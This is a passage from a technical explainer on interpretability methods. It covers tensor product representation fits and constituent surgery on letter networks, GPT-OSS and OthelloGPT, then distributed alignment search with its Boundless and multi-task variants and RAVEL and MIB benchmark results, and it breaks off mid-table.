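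Methods that look for individual directions can miss that two directions represent the same feature in different positions. Wattenberg and Viégas consider a sparse autoencoder applied to vectors of the form x + Ay, where x and y are built from the same features. The autoencoder would probably find two separate directions for each feature, v and Av, with no sign that they are related. Wattenberg and Viégas call these directions "echo features". In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) recovered separate linear probes for an Othello-playing model from shared vectors for squares and colours.

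### Why the fit needs unfamiliar pairs

The prediction about C depends on the letter vectors having fewer dimensions than there are letters. If each of three letters has its own dimension, as in A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (0, 0, 1), no letter is a combination of the others. If each role also has its own dimension, f ⊗ r contains a single 1, in a cell that belongs to that pair alone. W can then assign any vector to that cell. The formula still has the form of a TPR, but it acts as a lookup table with an arbitrary entry for every combination of letter and role. The fits to the reversal network had nearly this much freedom, because they used 20 numbers per vector for 26 letters and 21 bidirectional roles.

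A good fit on familiar pairs can't show that the network combines fillers and roles systematically. McCoy and colleagues demonstrated this with two encoders whose structure they knew. One computed a TPR from random filler and role vectors. The other gave each filler-role pair its own unrelated random vector and summed them. They left both encoders untrained and trained a decoder to reproduce lists from each encoder's vectors with over 99% accuracy. DISCOVER then approximated both encoders well, although the second had no systematic binding.

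One experiment separated the two cases by removing certain item-position pairs from the lists used for fitting, so that, for example, C never appeared in third position. The fit was then tested on lists containing these pairs. It still worked for the TPR encoder and failed completely for the other one. The network under study may have seen the withheld pairs during its own training, so the test shows how its activations are organised, not whether it can handle new combinations.

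Guessing can succeed on this test because the familiar pairs fill most of the positions. If a list has three withheld pairs, three letters and three places remain, and a random assignment gets them all right one time in six. With n withheld pairs, the chance is 1/n!, and a fit's success rate has to exceed this to count as evidence of systematic binding.

The fit also needs a penalty that encourages the letter and role vectors to share dimensions. McCoy and colleagues use one that pushes whole dimensions of these vectors to zero, and they set its strength using a separate group of withheld pairs. For recurrent networks that copied lists, the penalty raised accuracy on lists with two withheld pairs from 77% to 98%. An unpenalised fit could therefore fail on new pairs even when the network's activations were systematic. Most of the trained networks in the study, including language models, passed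 the test.

### Learning the roles

For some tasks, none of the obvious role schemes works well. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) studied a recurrent network that performed SCAN, a task of translating commands into actions. For example, *jump opposite left* should produce two left turns and a jump. The network was right on 98.5% of test commands. Replacing its encodings with TPRs reduced accuracy to 44% with the best hand-written role scheme, Wickelroles, and to between 4% and 11% with the others.

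In the next experiment, a second network chose the roles. This role learning network reads the command and, for each word, computes weights over 50 trainable role vectors. The weighted average becomes the word's role vector. The rest of the procedure is the same as in DISCOVER, except for a penalty that encourages the network to put all of a word's weight on one role. The resulting approximations gave the correct output 94.8% of the time.

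Since mixtures of roles are more flexible than a fixed set of positions, the researchers also assigned each word only its highest-weighted role. Accuracy fell to 81.7%, but rose to 92.4% after they fitted a new TPR to these single roles, so most of the success didn't depend on mixtures.

Only 16 of the 50 roles were used. The researchers examined them and wrote 47 rules that predicted every role in 98.7% of the commands. Some roles indicate the overall structure of a command. Role 30 occurs only with the word *and*, and role 17 occurs only in commands with *after*, where the network has to carry out the second part first. Most of the others record positions within one part of a command. For example, the last word before *after* always has role 8, and the last word of the command has role 46.

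However, these roles do not depend only on position. In the part that follows *after*, the first word can get a different role if that part ends in *thrice*. The first word's role vector then carries information about *thrice*, so its component depends on more than the word itself and its position. The learned scheme describes the network's activations accurately, but it separates the words less cleanly than left-to-right positions would.

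### Replacing one item

So far, the tests have replaced the whole activation. To find out whether the network responds to the individual parts, Soulos and colleagues introduced constituent surgery, which subtracts the vector for one filler-role pair and adds the vector for another:

h′ = h − W(f_old ⊗ r) + W(f_new ⊗ r)

For instance, they took the encoding of *jump opposite left*, subtracted the vector for *opposite* in its role, and added the one for *around*. The decoder should then produce the actions for *jump around left*. If the new word changed the roles of other words, they updated those components too. The outputs were usually correct even after several replacements in a row. Surgery can also move an item by keeping the filler and changing the role.

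Unlike an interchange intervention, surgery needs no source input, because both vectors come from the fitted formula. DISCOVER is trained only to reproduce activations, not on interventions as distributed alignment search is, so a successful edit is additional evidence. Surgery also keeps the remainder, so it tests whether changing one component has the right effect while the remainder is still there. Full replacement discards the remainder to test whether the decoder can do without it.

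Testing for systematic binding requires withheld item-position pairs. With familiar pairs, subtracting one pair's vector and adding another's would work just as well if the network summed an unrelated vector for each pair.

### What a good fit leaves open

Several other schemes bind fillers to roles by multiplication. One multiplies the two vectors number by number, so that (2, 3) and (5, 1) give (10, 3). The tensor product of these vectors is [10 2 / 15 3], and this scheme keeps only its diagonal, as *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2020) notes. Holographic reduced representations instead add up groups of entries from the tensor product matrix. According to *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures* (Hiratani and Sompolinsky, 2022), the holographic scheme is noisy and less accurate than the full tensor product, but for vectors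 of length N it needs only N numbers instead of N².

In all these schemes, the result is a linear function of the full table. A suitable W can therefore reproduce any of them, so DISCOVER will fit a network that uses any one of them. McCoy and colleagues accept that a good fit doesn't show which scheme the network uses, because their hypothesis is about what the schemes have in common.

A fit can also contain distinctions that the network lacks. If a network records only positions from the left, a bidirectional fit can still match it perfectly by giving the same vector to all roles with the same left-to-right position. The near-perfect bidirectional score for the reversal network therefore doesn't establish that the network tracks positions from both ends, especially as right-to-left roles did almost as well. Testing this would require simplifying the fitted TPR until any further simplification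 lowered its accuracy, which McCoy and colleagues leave to future work.

The formula also does not describe how the network computes its vectors. A recurrent network has no built-in operation that multiplies a letter vector by a role vector. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that transformers might compute something similar through attention, which multiplies vectors from other tokens by learned matrices and adds the results, much like the sum of Mᵣf terms. They caution that the match is inexact, partly because transformers also apply nonlinear operations. For recurrent networks, Soulos and colleagues suggest fitting TPRs to unfinished inputs. Comparing the activation after *jump right* with the one after *jump right twice* would show how the network updates its vector when a new word arrives.

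## Do trained networks store items bound to positions?

The list-reversing network is one case in a larger study. McCoy and colleagues trained 120 small networks on letter tasks and also examined seven language models. For each network, they tested whether a tensor product representation (TPR) could replace the network's own activations.

### Letters in four kinds of network

The small networks copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. Interleaving takes letters alternately from the two ends, so Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z. The researchers used four architectures. A recurrent network processes one letter at a time, while a multi-layer perceptron takes in the whole list at once and passes it through a fixed series of layers. A transformer, the architecture of most language models, computes one vector per letter. Since each of those vectors might hold only its own letter, the researchers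 also built a "bottleneck" transformer, whose decoder can access only the vector at the first letter, so that vector has to contain the entire list.

They trained ten networks for each of twelve combinations of task and architecture, and fitted five role schemes to every network. Bidirectional roles, which count a letter's position from both ends, worked in all twelve. Given the fitted vectors, the decoders produced the right list 97.3% of the time for bottleneck transformers trained to reverse lists, and more than 99% of the time for every other combination. Part of this success is guaranteed, because a bidirectional role includes both one-way positions and so can't fit worse than either. Interleaving is therefore the most informative task, since bidirectional roles succeeded there and positions counted from one end usually failed.

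Bag-of-words roles, which ignore order, failed on all three tasks. Wickelroles, which are based on a letter's neighbours, did worse than bidirectional roles in every setting, even though there are far more of them.

The results were less clear for the networks that sorted letters alphabetically. Bag-of-words roles fitted these networks reasonably well, but bidirectional roles fitted better in most architectures, so the vectors still held some information about the original order. Even the best scheme gave the right output only 87% of the time for the ordinary transformers and 94% for the recurrent networks. Perhaps a TPR describes these networks only roughly, or perhaps they use roles the researchers didn't try.

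### The vector at a full stop

A language model has one vector per token in each layer rather than a single vector for the sentence, and each vector can draw only on its own token and earlier ones. The full stop is the first token whose vectors can draw on the whole sentence, so McCoy and colleagues fitted TPRs to the vectors there. They studied five layers in each of seven models, from GPT-2-XL (2019) to GPT-OSS-20b (2025).

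They used three kinds of text: lists of three to five nouns, simple sentences such as *The spy helped the poet*, and longer sentences with varied grammar. To find out what the vectors contained, they trained a separate decoder, a small transformer, to write out the text from the full stop's vector alone. The decoders recovered every simple sentence word for word. They typically recovered over 85% of the lists and over half of the longer sentences.

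The researchers then gave the decoders fitted vectors instead of real ones. Some coordinates of a language model's vectors contain very large numbers that hardly affect its behaviour, so they first rescaled all coordinates to have the same spread. For simple sentences, a TPR with three roles (subject, verb and object) gave perfect results. For lists, 12 bidirectional roles worked about as well as the real vectors. Using the preceding word as the role required 301 roles and did much worse, even though the preceding words were enough to determine the order because no word occurred twice in a list.

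For the longer sentences, bidirectional roles also beat roles based on grammar. This surprised the researchers, since earlier work had found a lot of grammatical information in language models. Bidirectional roles still worked best when new decoders had to write out a grammatical analysis of the sentence, so the result doesn't seem to be due to the first decoders having learned to write words in their original order. The full stop therefore seems to store mainly the sequence of words.

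A decoder trained for the purpose can extract information the language model never uses. The next experiment avoided this problem by having the language model itself use the fitted vectors.

### Replacing GPT-OSS's input vectors

GPT-OSS-20b performed six tasks. It solved arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 × 3, drew conclusions from syllogisms and predicted the output of short Python programs. It also changed active sentences to passive, past tense to present, and statements to questions. Its accuracy was 76% on syllogisms, 94% on passives and over 96% on the other four.

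McCoy and colleagues fitted one TPR per layer for each task. They kept GPT-OSS's original vectors for the instructions and worked examples, because these were the same in every prompt. They replaced the vectors of all later input tokens, in all 25 layers, with the TPRs' approximations. GPT-OSS then generated its answer. Its layers processed the answer tokens as usual, but all the information they had about the specific problem came from the TPRs.

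The most successful role scheme models each token's vector as a sum of terms, one for that token and one for each input token before it. In *The spy helped the poet*, the vector for *helped* is the sum of the terms for *The*, *spy* and *helped*. Each role combines the item's position with the position of the token whose vector contains it. *Spy* therefore has one role in the vector for *helped* (subject noun, stored at the verb) and another in the vector for *poet* (subject noun, stored at the object noun). This lets an adjective, for instance, affect the vector of the noun it describes differently from the vectors of other nouns.

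With this scheme, GPT-OSS's accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of its original level on every task, with the largest gap in arithmetic. Schemes in which each vector held only its own token did worse. Bidirectional positions also did worse, though only slightly on the three sentence tasks.

The winning scheme had more roles than the bidirectional one in five of the six tasks, which could have given it an unfair advantage. But it also won on syllogisms, where it had fewer roles (1,772 versus 1,956). In the Python task, a scheme with 99 task-specific roles, which put only one token in each vector, did slightly better than one with 1,329 bidirectional roles.

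The arithmetic result also implies that GPT-OSS can multiply while it is writing the answer. The formula has no term that depends on two numbers jointly, so the fitted vectors for 7 + −6 × 3 contain no separate entry for the product −18, yet GPT-OSS usually got the answer right. It may normally start multiplying earlier, since the real vectors could contain the product in the part the formula doesn't capture.

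The researchers wrote the role schemes by hand and built a good deal of analysis into some roles. In arithmetic, a number's role records whether the number is negative and which operators have already appeared. These details help determine the order of operations, and the scheme supplies them before fitting begins. They also make a number's component depend on more than the number and its place. As in the earlier letter experiments, a good fit can include distinctions that the network doesn't make, so it doesn't establish that GPT-OSS analyses arithmetic this way.

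### Changing an item and changing its position

Full replacement tests all the components together. To test them one at a time, McCoy and colleagues used constituent surgery. Some edits replaced one item with another in the same role, and others moved an item to a new role, as in this one:

h′ = h − W(*polite* ⊗ object adjective) + W(*polite* ⊗ subject adjective)

After this edit, GPT-OSS should treat *The economists stopped the polite tourists* as if it were *The polite economists stopped the tourists*. A successful edit is evidence that the position is part of the representation. Unlike some transformers, GPT-OSS doesn't add position vectors to its activations, so its layers must have computed the information that the edit changes.

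Each edit has to cover every vector that should contain the item. To turn *spy* into *astronaut*, the researchers edited the vectors for *spy* and all later tokens, in every layer. They tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, 100 times each. These are some of the results:

| Edit | What changes | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Replace 3 with 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 | item | 98% |
| Swap two numbers in an expression | position | 98% |
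| Replace a letter in a Python list | item | 99% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | position | 95% |
| Change which function the program calls | item | 95% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | position | 98% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | position | 89% |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | position | 96% |

The average over all 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%, so the edits outside this table did somewhat worse. In the letter networks, nearly every edit succeeded, and edits to the full-stop vectors worked almost as often as the decoders decoded the unedited vectors correctly.

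Editing only the vectors of the token in question worked almost as well as the full edit for replacing items, but much worse for changing positions. This suggests that an item's identity is stored mainly at its own token, while information about its position is spread over the tokens that follow.

Since bidirectional roles had fitted the sentence tasks fairly well, an edit that moves an adjective might only be changing its place in the word order. Two sentences can separate this from a change in grammar:

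- *The dancer behind the popular tutor recognized the librarian.*
- *The dancer recognized the popular tutor behind the librarian.*

In both sentences, moving *popular* to *librarian* makes it the eighth word instead of the fifth. But in the sentence that begins *The dancer behind*, the adjective moves from a phrase about the subject to the object, while in the other it moves from the object to a phrase about the object. If only word order mattered, the edit computed for one sentence would also work in the other.

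In sentences with prepositional phrases, the right edit succeeded at least 94% of the time and the edit from the other sentence at most 7%. The difference was smaller with relative clauses, where the right edit succeeded at least 98% of the time and the edit from the other sentence up to 61%. GPT-OSS's vectors therefore reflect grammar, but word order may also play a part.

### Pairs that are missing from the fitting data

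Replacement and editing would work just as well if a network used an unrelated vector for each familiar pair, so evidence of systematic binding has to come from the withheld-pair test.

Withholding a pair completely is hard. Suppose *doctor* never appears as the subject in the fitting data but does appear as the second word in some other role. If the network's vectors partly follow word order, those sentences reveal something about *doctor* as subject. McCoy and colleagues therefore used fixed sentence templates, in which the subject is always in the same place, so withholding a word from the subject role also withholds it from that place. In the letter tasks, they withheld A from the first place, B from the second, and so on up to F, and applied matching restrictions to places counted from the right.

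For n withheld pairs, the chance baseline is 1/n!, which is 50% for two pairs but under 1% for five, so inputs with many withheld pairs are the best test.

The fits to the letter networks did well above chance on these harder inputs in eleven of the twelve settings. The exception was the ordinary transformer that interleaved letters, although its fit had made no errors on the separate withheld pairs that the researchers used for tuning. In the language models, the fits to full-stop vectors beat the baseline at nearly every layer and failed only at the first.

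The penalty that makes fillers and roles share dimensions was often essential. In tuning experiments on three language models, accuracy on inputs with five withheld pairs was 0% without the penalty and 86% to 90% with it. The penalty mattered less in GPT-OSS. On the tuning inputs, which had two withheld pairs, accuracy on the three sentence tasks reached 100% even without the penalty, and adding it raised accuracy on syllogisms from 79% to 94%.

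Arithmetic was the only one of GPT-OSS's six tasks where the fit failed. Even with the penalty, it got 43% of the tuning inputs right, below the 50% expected from guessing. The small number of digits may explain this. The researchers withheld three digits from each position, so the fit had to learn what that position does to a digit's vector from the other seven. If the ten digit vectors span more than seven dimensions, those seven can't determine what the position does to the withheld three. The failure is therefore weak evidence that GPT-OSS lacks systematic binding in arithmetic, but it means the good arithmetic fit lacks the support that the other five have.

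### Four methods from one formula

If activations follow a TPR, this might explain why other analysis methods work. To test this, Zhang and McCoy fitted TPRs to sentences such as *the actor will see the chef*, built from 77 occupations and five verbs. They then used the fitted vectors to construct additive analogies, linear probes, sparse autoencoders and activation patches.

The formula fitted embedding models better than language models. In three embedding models, which turn a text into a vector for uses such as search, it explained 90% to 94% of the variance. In the final-layer full-stop vectors of three language models, it explained 64% for OLMo-2-13B, 71% for Qwen3-8B and 74% for GPT-OSS-20B. Zhang and McCoy suggest that this is because training optimises an embedding model's output to represent the text, but does not do this for a language model's full-stop vector. The formula left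 about a quarter to a third of the variance in the language models unexplained, even though the sentences differed in only three words.

An additive analogy uses the difference between two vectors to predict a third. Replacing *doctor* with *lawyer* as the subject should shift the sentence's vector by W((*lawyer* − *doctor*) ⊗ subject), whatever the verb and object are. The usual method instead computes this shift from the model's vectors for two other sentences. Across all the models, analogies that used the formula found the right sentence or list at least as often as the usual ones. In ModernBERT, one of the embedding models, the shifts measured in different sentences had a cosine similarity of 0.89 with each other and 0.94 with the shift from the formula.

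Zhang and McCoy constructed sparse autoencoders with one feature for each combination of word and position, such as "*actor* as subject", for a total of 159 features. In the language models, these autoencoders explained 98% to 99% of the variance, compared with 64% to 74% for the formula itself. The autoencoders can explain more because they receive the activation they have to reconstruct and can measure how strongly each feature is present in it, whereas the formula receives only the three words. The higher figures therefore don't mean that the words and their positions account for almost everything in the vectors.

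In the patching experiment, the model read a sentence such as *the actor will see the student* and then completed *the student will be seen by the*. Copying vectors from a run with *linguist* as the subject can change the answer from *actor* to *linguist*. Zhang and McCoy also patched in a change calculated from the fitted vectors for the two words. Across layers and token positions, the effects of the two kinds of patch correlated at 0.9998 or more in all three language models. Many positions probably contribute little to this comparison, because the vectors that affected the answer were mainly at the subject in early layers and at the final token in later ones.

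Much of this unification requires only the additive form. An analogy is a form of the four-point test, and a separate vector for each word in each position would also be enough to construct features and patches. The fits had enough dimensions to represent such separate vectors, with at least 128 numbers per word vector for 82 words and four numbers per role vector for three roles.

Zhang and McCoy therefore also ran a withheld-pair test. In the embedding models, they withheld seven nouns from the subject position and seven others from the object position. The explained variance was 97% for ordinary test sentences and 95% for those with withheld pairs. Some of that 95% is easy, since a sentence with an unfamiliar subject still has a familiar verb and usually a familiar object. The test is stricter for their recurrent networks for lists of numbers, because the decoder has to output every number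 correctly. It did so for 94% of the lists with withheld pairs.

### Squares and colours in Othello

In the board game Othello, the squares are the natural roles. OthelloGPT is a small transformer that learned from 20 million game transcripts to predict legal moves. It never received a picture of the board, but linear probes can read the board from its activations. The probes use 192 directions, one for each combination of the 64 squares and three possible contents: empty, a piece of the player whose turn it is, or an opponent's piece.

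Lee and colleagues replaced these with a probe that shares vectors. A learned matrix turns the activation into a table B, and the score for square s having content c is

score = rₛᵀ B f_c

where rₛ is the vector for the square and f_c the vector for its content. With 52 numbers per square and two per content, the probe matched the 99% accuracy of the linear probes while using 58% as many parameters. A general-purpose compression of the linear probes to the same size reached only 85%, so the division into squares and contents captures more than the fact that the probes are compressible.

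High accuracy is still not evidence that OthelloGPT itself shares vectors between squares. As a control, the researchers gave every combination of square and content its own random vector and represented each board as the sum of the 64 vectors for its squares. The random vectors had no shared structure, but a TPR probe trained on these sums also reached 99% accuracy. The probe only has to distinguish the possible contents of each square, and many kinds of vectors make this possible.

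The learned square vectors provide better evidence. About 60% of each square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were also its neighbours on the board. Row and column distances between squares explained 54% of the variation in the similarity of their vectors, compared with 24% for the random control. Some of the board geometry in the vectors therefore comes from the probe and from the positions that occur in real games, but OthelloGPT's activations add to it.

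The researchers also used the probe to change the contents of squares in OthelloGPT's activations. The model's predicted moves then matched the altered board with almost no errors. But edits with ordinary linear probes worked about as well, and the researchers tuned the edit strength separately for each test case. Lee and colleagues therefore conclude only that OthelloGPT's linear directions can be factored into shared parts, not that the model itself represents the board as a TPR.

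*Hyperdimensional Probe* (Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a way to read bound information from language models. It uses vector symbolic architectures, which combine vectors by operations such as multiplication and addition. As McCoy and colleagues point out, both probes read information from an activation, while DISCOVER tries to reconstruct the whole activation. Reconstruction is needed to measure how much of the activation the proposed structure leaves out.

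### Are the networks using symbols?

Cognitive scientists have argued since the 1980s about what successful neural networks imply for theories that explain thought as the manipulation of symbols. Eliminativists hold that such theories are at best rough descriptions, which an account of the network itself can replace. Implementationalists hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one. McCoy and colleagues favour limitivism, a position between the two that Smolensky proposed in 1988. It holds that networks approach a symbol system in some limit, such as unlimited training or size, but that real networks only approximate one.

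The edits to GPT-OSS succeeded 90.3% of the time, which suggests that the model's behaviour depends on the components. The failures suggest that it doesn't treat them exactly as a symbol system would. An implementationalist, who holds that networks implement symbol systems, could reply that the failures come from the analysis. If GPT-OSS uses slightly different roles from the ones the researchers wrote down, some edits will fail even if its own symbols are exact.

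At GPT-OSS's middle layer, the decoder recovered 71% of the longer sentences from their real full-stop vectors but 96% from the fitted ones, although it had trained only on real vectors. McCoy and colleagues infer that the real vectors contain an imperfect TPR, which the decoder learned to rely on, and that the fitted vectors contain a cleaner version of it.

The formula takes the correct words and their positions as input and uses vectors estimated from 200,000 sentences, so it removes whatever varies from sentence to sentence for other reasons, just as averaging removes noise from repeated measurements. The decoder's improvement is good evidence that it relied on the additive part of the vectors. But the rest of each vector could still be useful to GPT-OSS for purposes other than recalling the sentence. When GPT-OSS itself used fitted vectors in the six tasks, its accuracy did not improve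 by close to 25 points.

Eliminativists might also object to the choice of tasks. A network can't reverse a list or put a sentence into the passive unless it distinguishes the same items in different positions, so the networks had to record items and positions in some form. That requirement doesn't explain the withheld-pair results, because a network could have met it with an unrelated vector for each pair, and most networks in the study didn't. The choice of tasks does limit how far the conclusion extends, because all the inputs came from templates and a short symbolic program could perform every task perfectly.

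On such tasks, a network gains little by departing from exact symbols. McCoy and colleagues suggest that in ordinary language, such departures might help a network combine systematic rules with statistical judgments. Testing this would require fitting TPRs to much more varied text, for which researchers can't easily write down the roles in advance.

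## How is a rotation trained to isolate one variable?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation of a network's activations such that swapping one block of the new coordinates between two inputs changes the output as if a single named variable had changed. DISCOVER, by contrast, learns to reproduce the activations.

### The training loop

The researcher first writes down a causal model, which is a small program with named variables that solves the same task as the network. For the equality task with four objects, an obvious choice has two intermediate variables, "w = x" and "y = z", and answers "true" if both have the same value. The researcher also chooses a layer, a token position if there are several, and a block size k. Training then repeats these steps over many pairs of inputs:

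1. Run the network on the base and the source, and record both activations.
2. Multiply both by the current rotation Q.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source.
4. Rotate the result back.
5. Continue the network's run on the base with this altered activation.
6. In the causal model, give the chosen variable its value from the source, keep the base's values for the others, and compute the answer.
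7. Adjust Q so that the network's answer moves towards the causal model's. The network's own weights never change.

Suppose the base is A A B C, where only the first pair matches, and the source is D E F F, where only the second pair matches. The answer is "false" for both. If the swap transfers only the value of "w = x", both pairs count as non-matching, so the answer should become "true". The answer would stay "false" if the intervention had no effect or if it copied the whole activation from the source.

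Steps 2 to 4 amount to

h* = Qᵀ[(I − D)Qh_base + DQh_source]

where D is a diagonal matrix with ones in its first k places and zeros elsewhere, and Qᵀ (the transpose of Q) equals Q⁻¹ because Q is orthogonal. Geiger and colleagues then minimise the cross-entropy loss

L(Q) = −Σ log p(y* | h*)

summed over the pairs. Here y* is the causal model's answer and p is the probability that the network gives it after the swap.

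Ordinary gradient descent on the entries of Q would soon make it non-orthogonal. The usual solution, built into the software library PyTorch, is to compute Q from another matrix A, whose entries above the diagonal are the negatives of those below it. Q is the matrix exponential of A:

Q = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

The matrix Q = exp(A) is orthogonal whatever the entries below A's diagonal are, because Aᵀ = −A implies that QᵀQ = exp(−A)exp(A) = I. Training can therefore adjust those entries freely. With two neurons, there is only one such entry, the angle of rotation.

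In the earlier two-neuron example, the activation was the point (x₁, x₂) rotated by 45 degrees. Suppose the later layers multiply the two numbers, the base is (3, 1) and the source is (5, 2). After a swap of x₁, the answer should be 5 × 1 = 5. Undoing a rotation of 45 degrees gives this result, but so does undoing one of about 143 degrees, because the altered activation then corresponds to roughly (2.904, 1.722), whose product is also 5. A second source, (4, 3), rules out the wrong angle, which gives 7.8 when the answer should be 4. Training therefore needs many varied pairs of base and source. Training can also get stuck at a poor rotation, so researchers often start from several random ones and keep the best result.

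For an activation of 4,096 numbers, Q has 16.8 million entries. Huang and colleagues use a cheaper version that learns only k perpendicular unit vectors, the rows of a matrix W:

h* = h_base + WᵀW(h_source − h_base)

This is the same intervention because the other coordinates keep their base values and need no rotation. A block of 128 coordinates then takes about half a million numbers.

### The first experiments

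Geiger et al. (2023) trained a three-layer network on the equality task until it was right on all test inputs, including objects absent from training. They compared three causal models that each solve the task. One computes both equalities, one computes only "w = x" and leaves the rest to the final step, and one stores only the identity of w. In the network's first layer, the best interchange accuracies were 1.00 for both equalities and 0.99 for "w = x" alone. For the identity of w, the best score in any layer was 0.55, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing.

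The first two causal models do not conflict, because the second is a less detailed version of the first. The network could have kept w intact until the final step, but evidently didn't, given the third model's low score. A search over groups of individual neurons reached only 0.60 for both equalities, so the researchers would have missed the variables without a rotation.

Training a second rotation inside a block, with the first rotation frozen, tests whether the block can be split into smaller variables. BERT's entailment block could be split into two words. The full block of 256 coordinates had an accuracy of 1.00 for entailment, and half of it was enough to transfer the identity of a word with an accuracy of 0.98. The block for "w = x" could not be split into objects, as the second rotation's accuracy for the identity of w was 0.51.

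These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the same pairs used to train the rotations. DAS was also tested on untrained networks that solved the equality task no better than chance. In small networks, no rotation raised interchange accuracy above chance. Accuracy did rise above chance once the layer had orders of magnitude more neurons than the 16 numbers in the input, because a large random network offers many more directions to search.

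### Learning the size of the block

DAS as described needs a block size in advance, and for an activation of 1,024 numbers there are 1,024 to try. Boundless DAS, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced, learns the size together with the rotation. Each coordinate gets a mask value m between 0 and 1, and the swap becomes a mixture:

new value = (1 − m) × base value + m × source value

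The mask for coordinate i depends on two trainable boundaries, a and b:

m = σ((i − a)/β) × σ((b − i)/β)

The sigmoid σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so m is close to 1 between the boundaries and close to 0 outside them. The temperature β sets how gradual the transition is. With boundaries at 0 and 100 and β = 10, coordinate 80 takes 88% of its value from the source and coordinate 120 takes 12%. With β = 1, they take almost 100% and almost 0%. Training starts with a high β, so that small shifts in a boundary affect the loss, and gradually lowers β. The final test uses mask values of exactly 0 or 1.

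Wu and colleagues used this method on Alpaca, a 2023 language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and Alpaca had to say "yes" if the amount was within the range and "no" otherwise. It was right 85% of the time. They tested four causal models:

| Intermediate variables | Best interchange accuracy | With a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the amount above the lower limit? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
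| Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper one? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The range itself | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The right-hand column matters because a swap often leaves the answer unchanged, which makes some causal models easier to match by accident. Relative to that column, the two causal models with yes-or-no comparisons scored much higher than the other two. A score can exceed Alpaca's own 85% because a swap sometimes corrects an error. When a variable had a detectable effect, its block took up only 5% to 10% of the coordinates.

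The table gives the best result over several layers, many token positions and three runs, so selection may have inflated some of the scores. Reusing a rotation in new conditions gives more convincing evidence. One rotation, trained on prompts with the range $5.49 to $8.49, worked equally well for $2.51 to $5.51 (0.94 and 0.95). Rotations trained on the standard prompts still scored 0.83 both when irrelevant text came first and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead. In a randomly initialised model of the same size, DAS reached up to 69%, barely above the 66% for always giving the most common answer, and accuracy fell to 0% in all the new conditions.

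### Keeping the other variables in place

In the equality task, the answer depends on both variables, so a swap that disturbed "y = z" would often produce the wrong answer and raise the training loss. Many tasks don't penalise such side effects. If the base is a question about which continent Paris is in and the source is about Tokyo, any swap that makes the model answer "Asia" has a low loss, even if it also copies the language.

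The RAVEL benchmark uses two scores. Cause is the share of swaps that change the chosen attribute as intended, and isolation is the share that leave another attribute unchanged, averaged over the other attributes. RAVEL covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with four to six attributes.

Huang and colleagues turned both scores into a training objective. For a block that should hold attribute A, their multi-task DAS minimises

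L = L_cause(A) + average of L_isolation(A′) over the other attributes A′

Both terms are cross-entropies. The correct answer is the source's value in the first term and the base's value in the second.

They compared eight methods on Llama-2-7B, using the activation at the last token of the entity's name. One test used new entities in familiar sentences and the other familiar entities in new sentences. The scores are averages of cause and isolation, in percent:

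| Method | New entities | New sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task mask over neurons | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Mask over neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |

A mask over neurons is also trained on interventions, to select which of the original coordinates to swap. Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. For both the principal components and the sparse autoencoder, a linear classifier selected the directions relevant to each attribute.

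An intervention that did nothing would score about 50, because its isolation score would be nearly perfect and its cause score close to zero. Half of the methods scored near or below 50 on both tests. Ordinary DAS scored about 7 points above that baseline, and the multi-task version scored 10 to 16 points above it.

The average hides a trade-off between the two scores, which is clearer for individual attributes. These are the results for new entities:

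| Attribute | DAS: cause | DAS: isolation | Multi-task: cause | Multi-task: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 86 | 67 | 69 | 92 |
| Country of a city | 84 | 30 | 66 | 83 |
| Language of a city | 74 | 36 | 52 | 86 |
| Past tense of a verb | 92 | 12 | 1 | 88 |

Ordinary DAS usually changed a city's country, but it also changed the answers to most questions about other attributes. Adding the isolation term removed most of these side effects but somewhat reduced the intended change. For the past tense, it also removed the intended change. A verb's past tense nearly determines the verb, so perhaps Llama-2-7B does not represent the two separately, and the block with the fewest side effects is one whose swap changes almost nothing. For every method, larger blocks generally raised the cause score and lowered isolation.

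Country and language were hard to separate with all the supervised methods, as were latitude and longitude. Language and continent were easier to separate. Since the methods had different training objectives, this pattern probably reflects how Llama-2-7B stores the attributes. Separation also improved with depth. Isolation for the country block rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to about 0.8 at layer 16.

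### DAS against other choices of coordinates

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, extended the comparison to more tasks and newer models. *MIB*, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, has a track for methods that locate a causal variable in an activation. Its tasks involve the following variables:

- In multiple-choice questions, the position of the right option and the letter that labels it. One set of questions is about the colour of an object named in the prompt, and another is about school science.
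- In the addition of two-digit numbers, whether there is a 1 to carry.
- In RAVEL, a city's country, continent and language.
- In sentences such as *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to*, the name and position of the repeated person.

All the methods except copying the whole vector learn from interventions with the causal model's answers, but they can choose different things to swap. Masks select from a fixed set of coordinates, which may be neurons, principal components or the features of an existing sparse autoencoder. DAS learns the coordinates themselves. These are some of the interchange accuracies, in percent, at the best layer for each method:

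| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | Autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option's position, colour questions (Llama-3.1-8B) | 91 | 73 | 74 | 65 | 68 |
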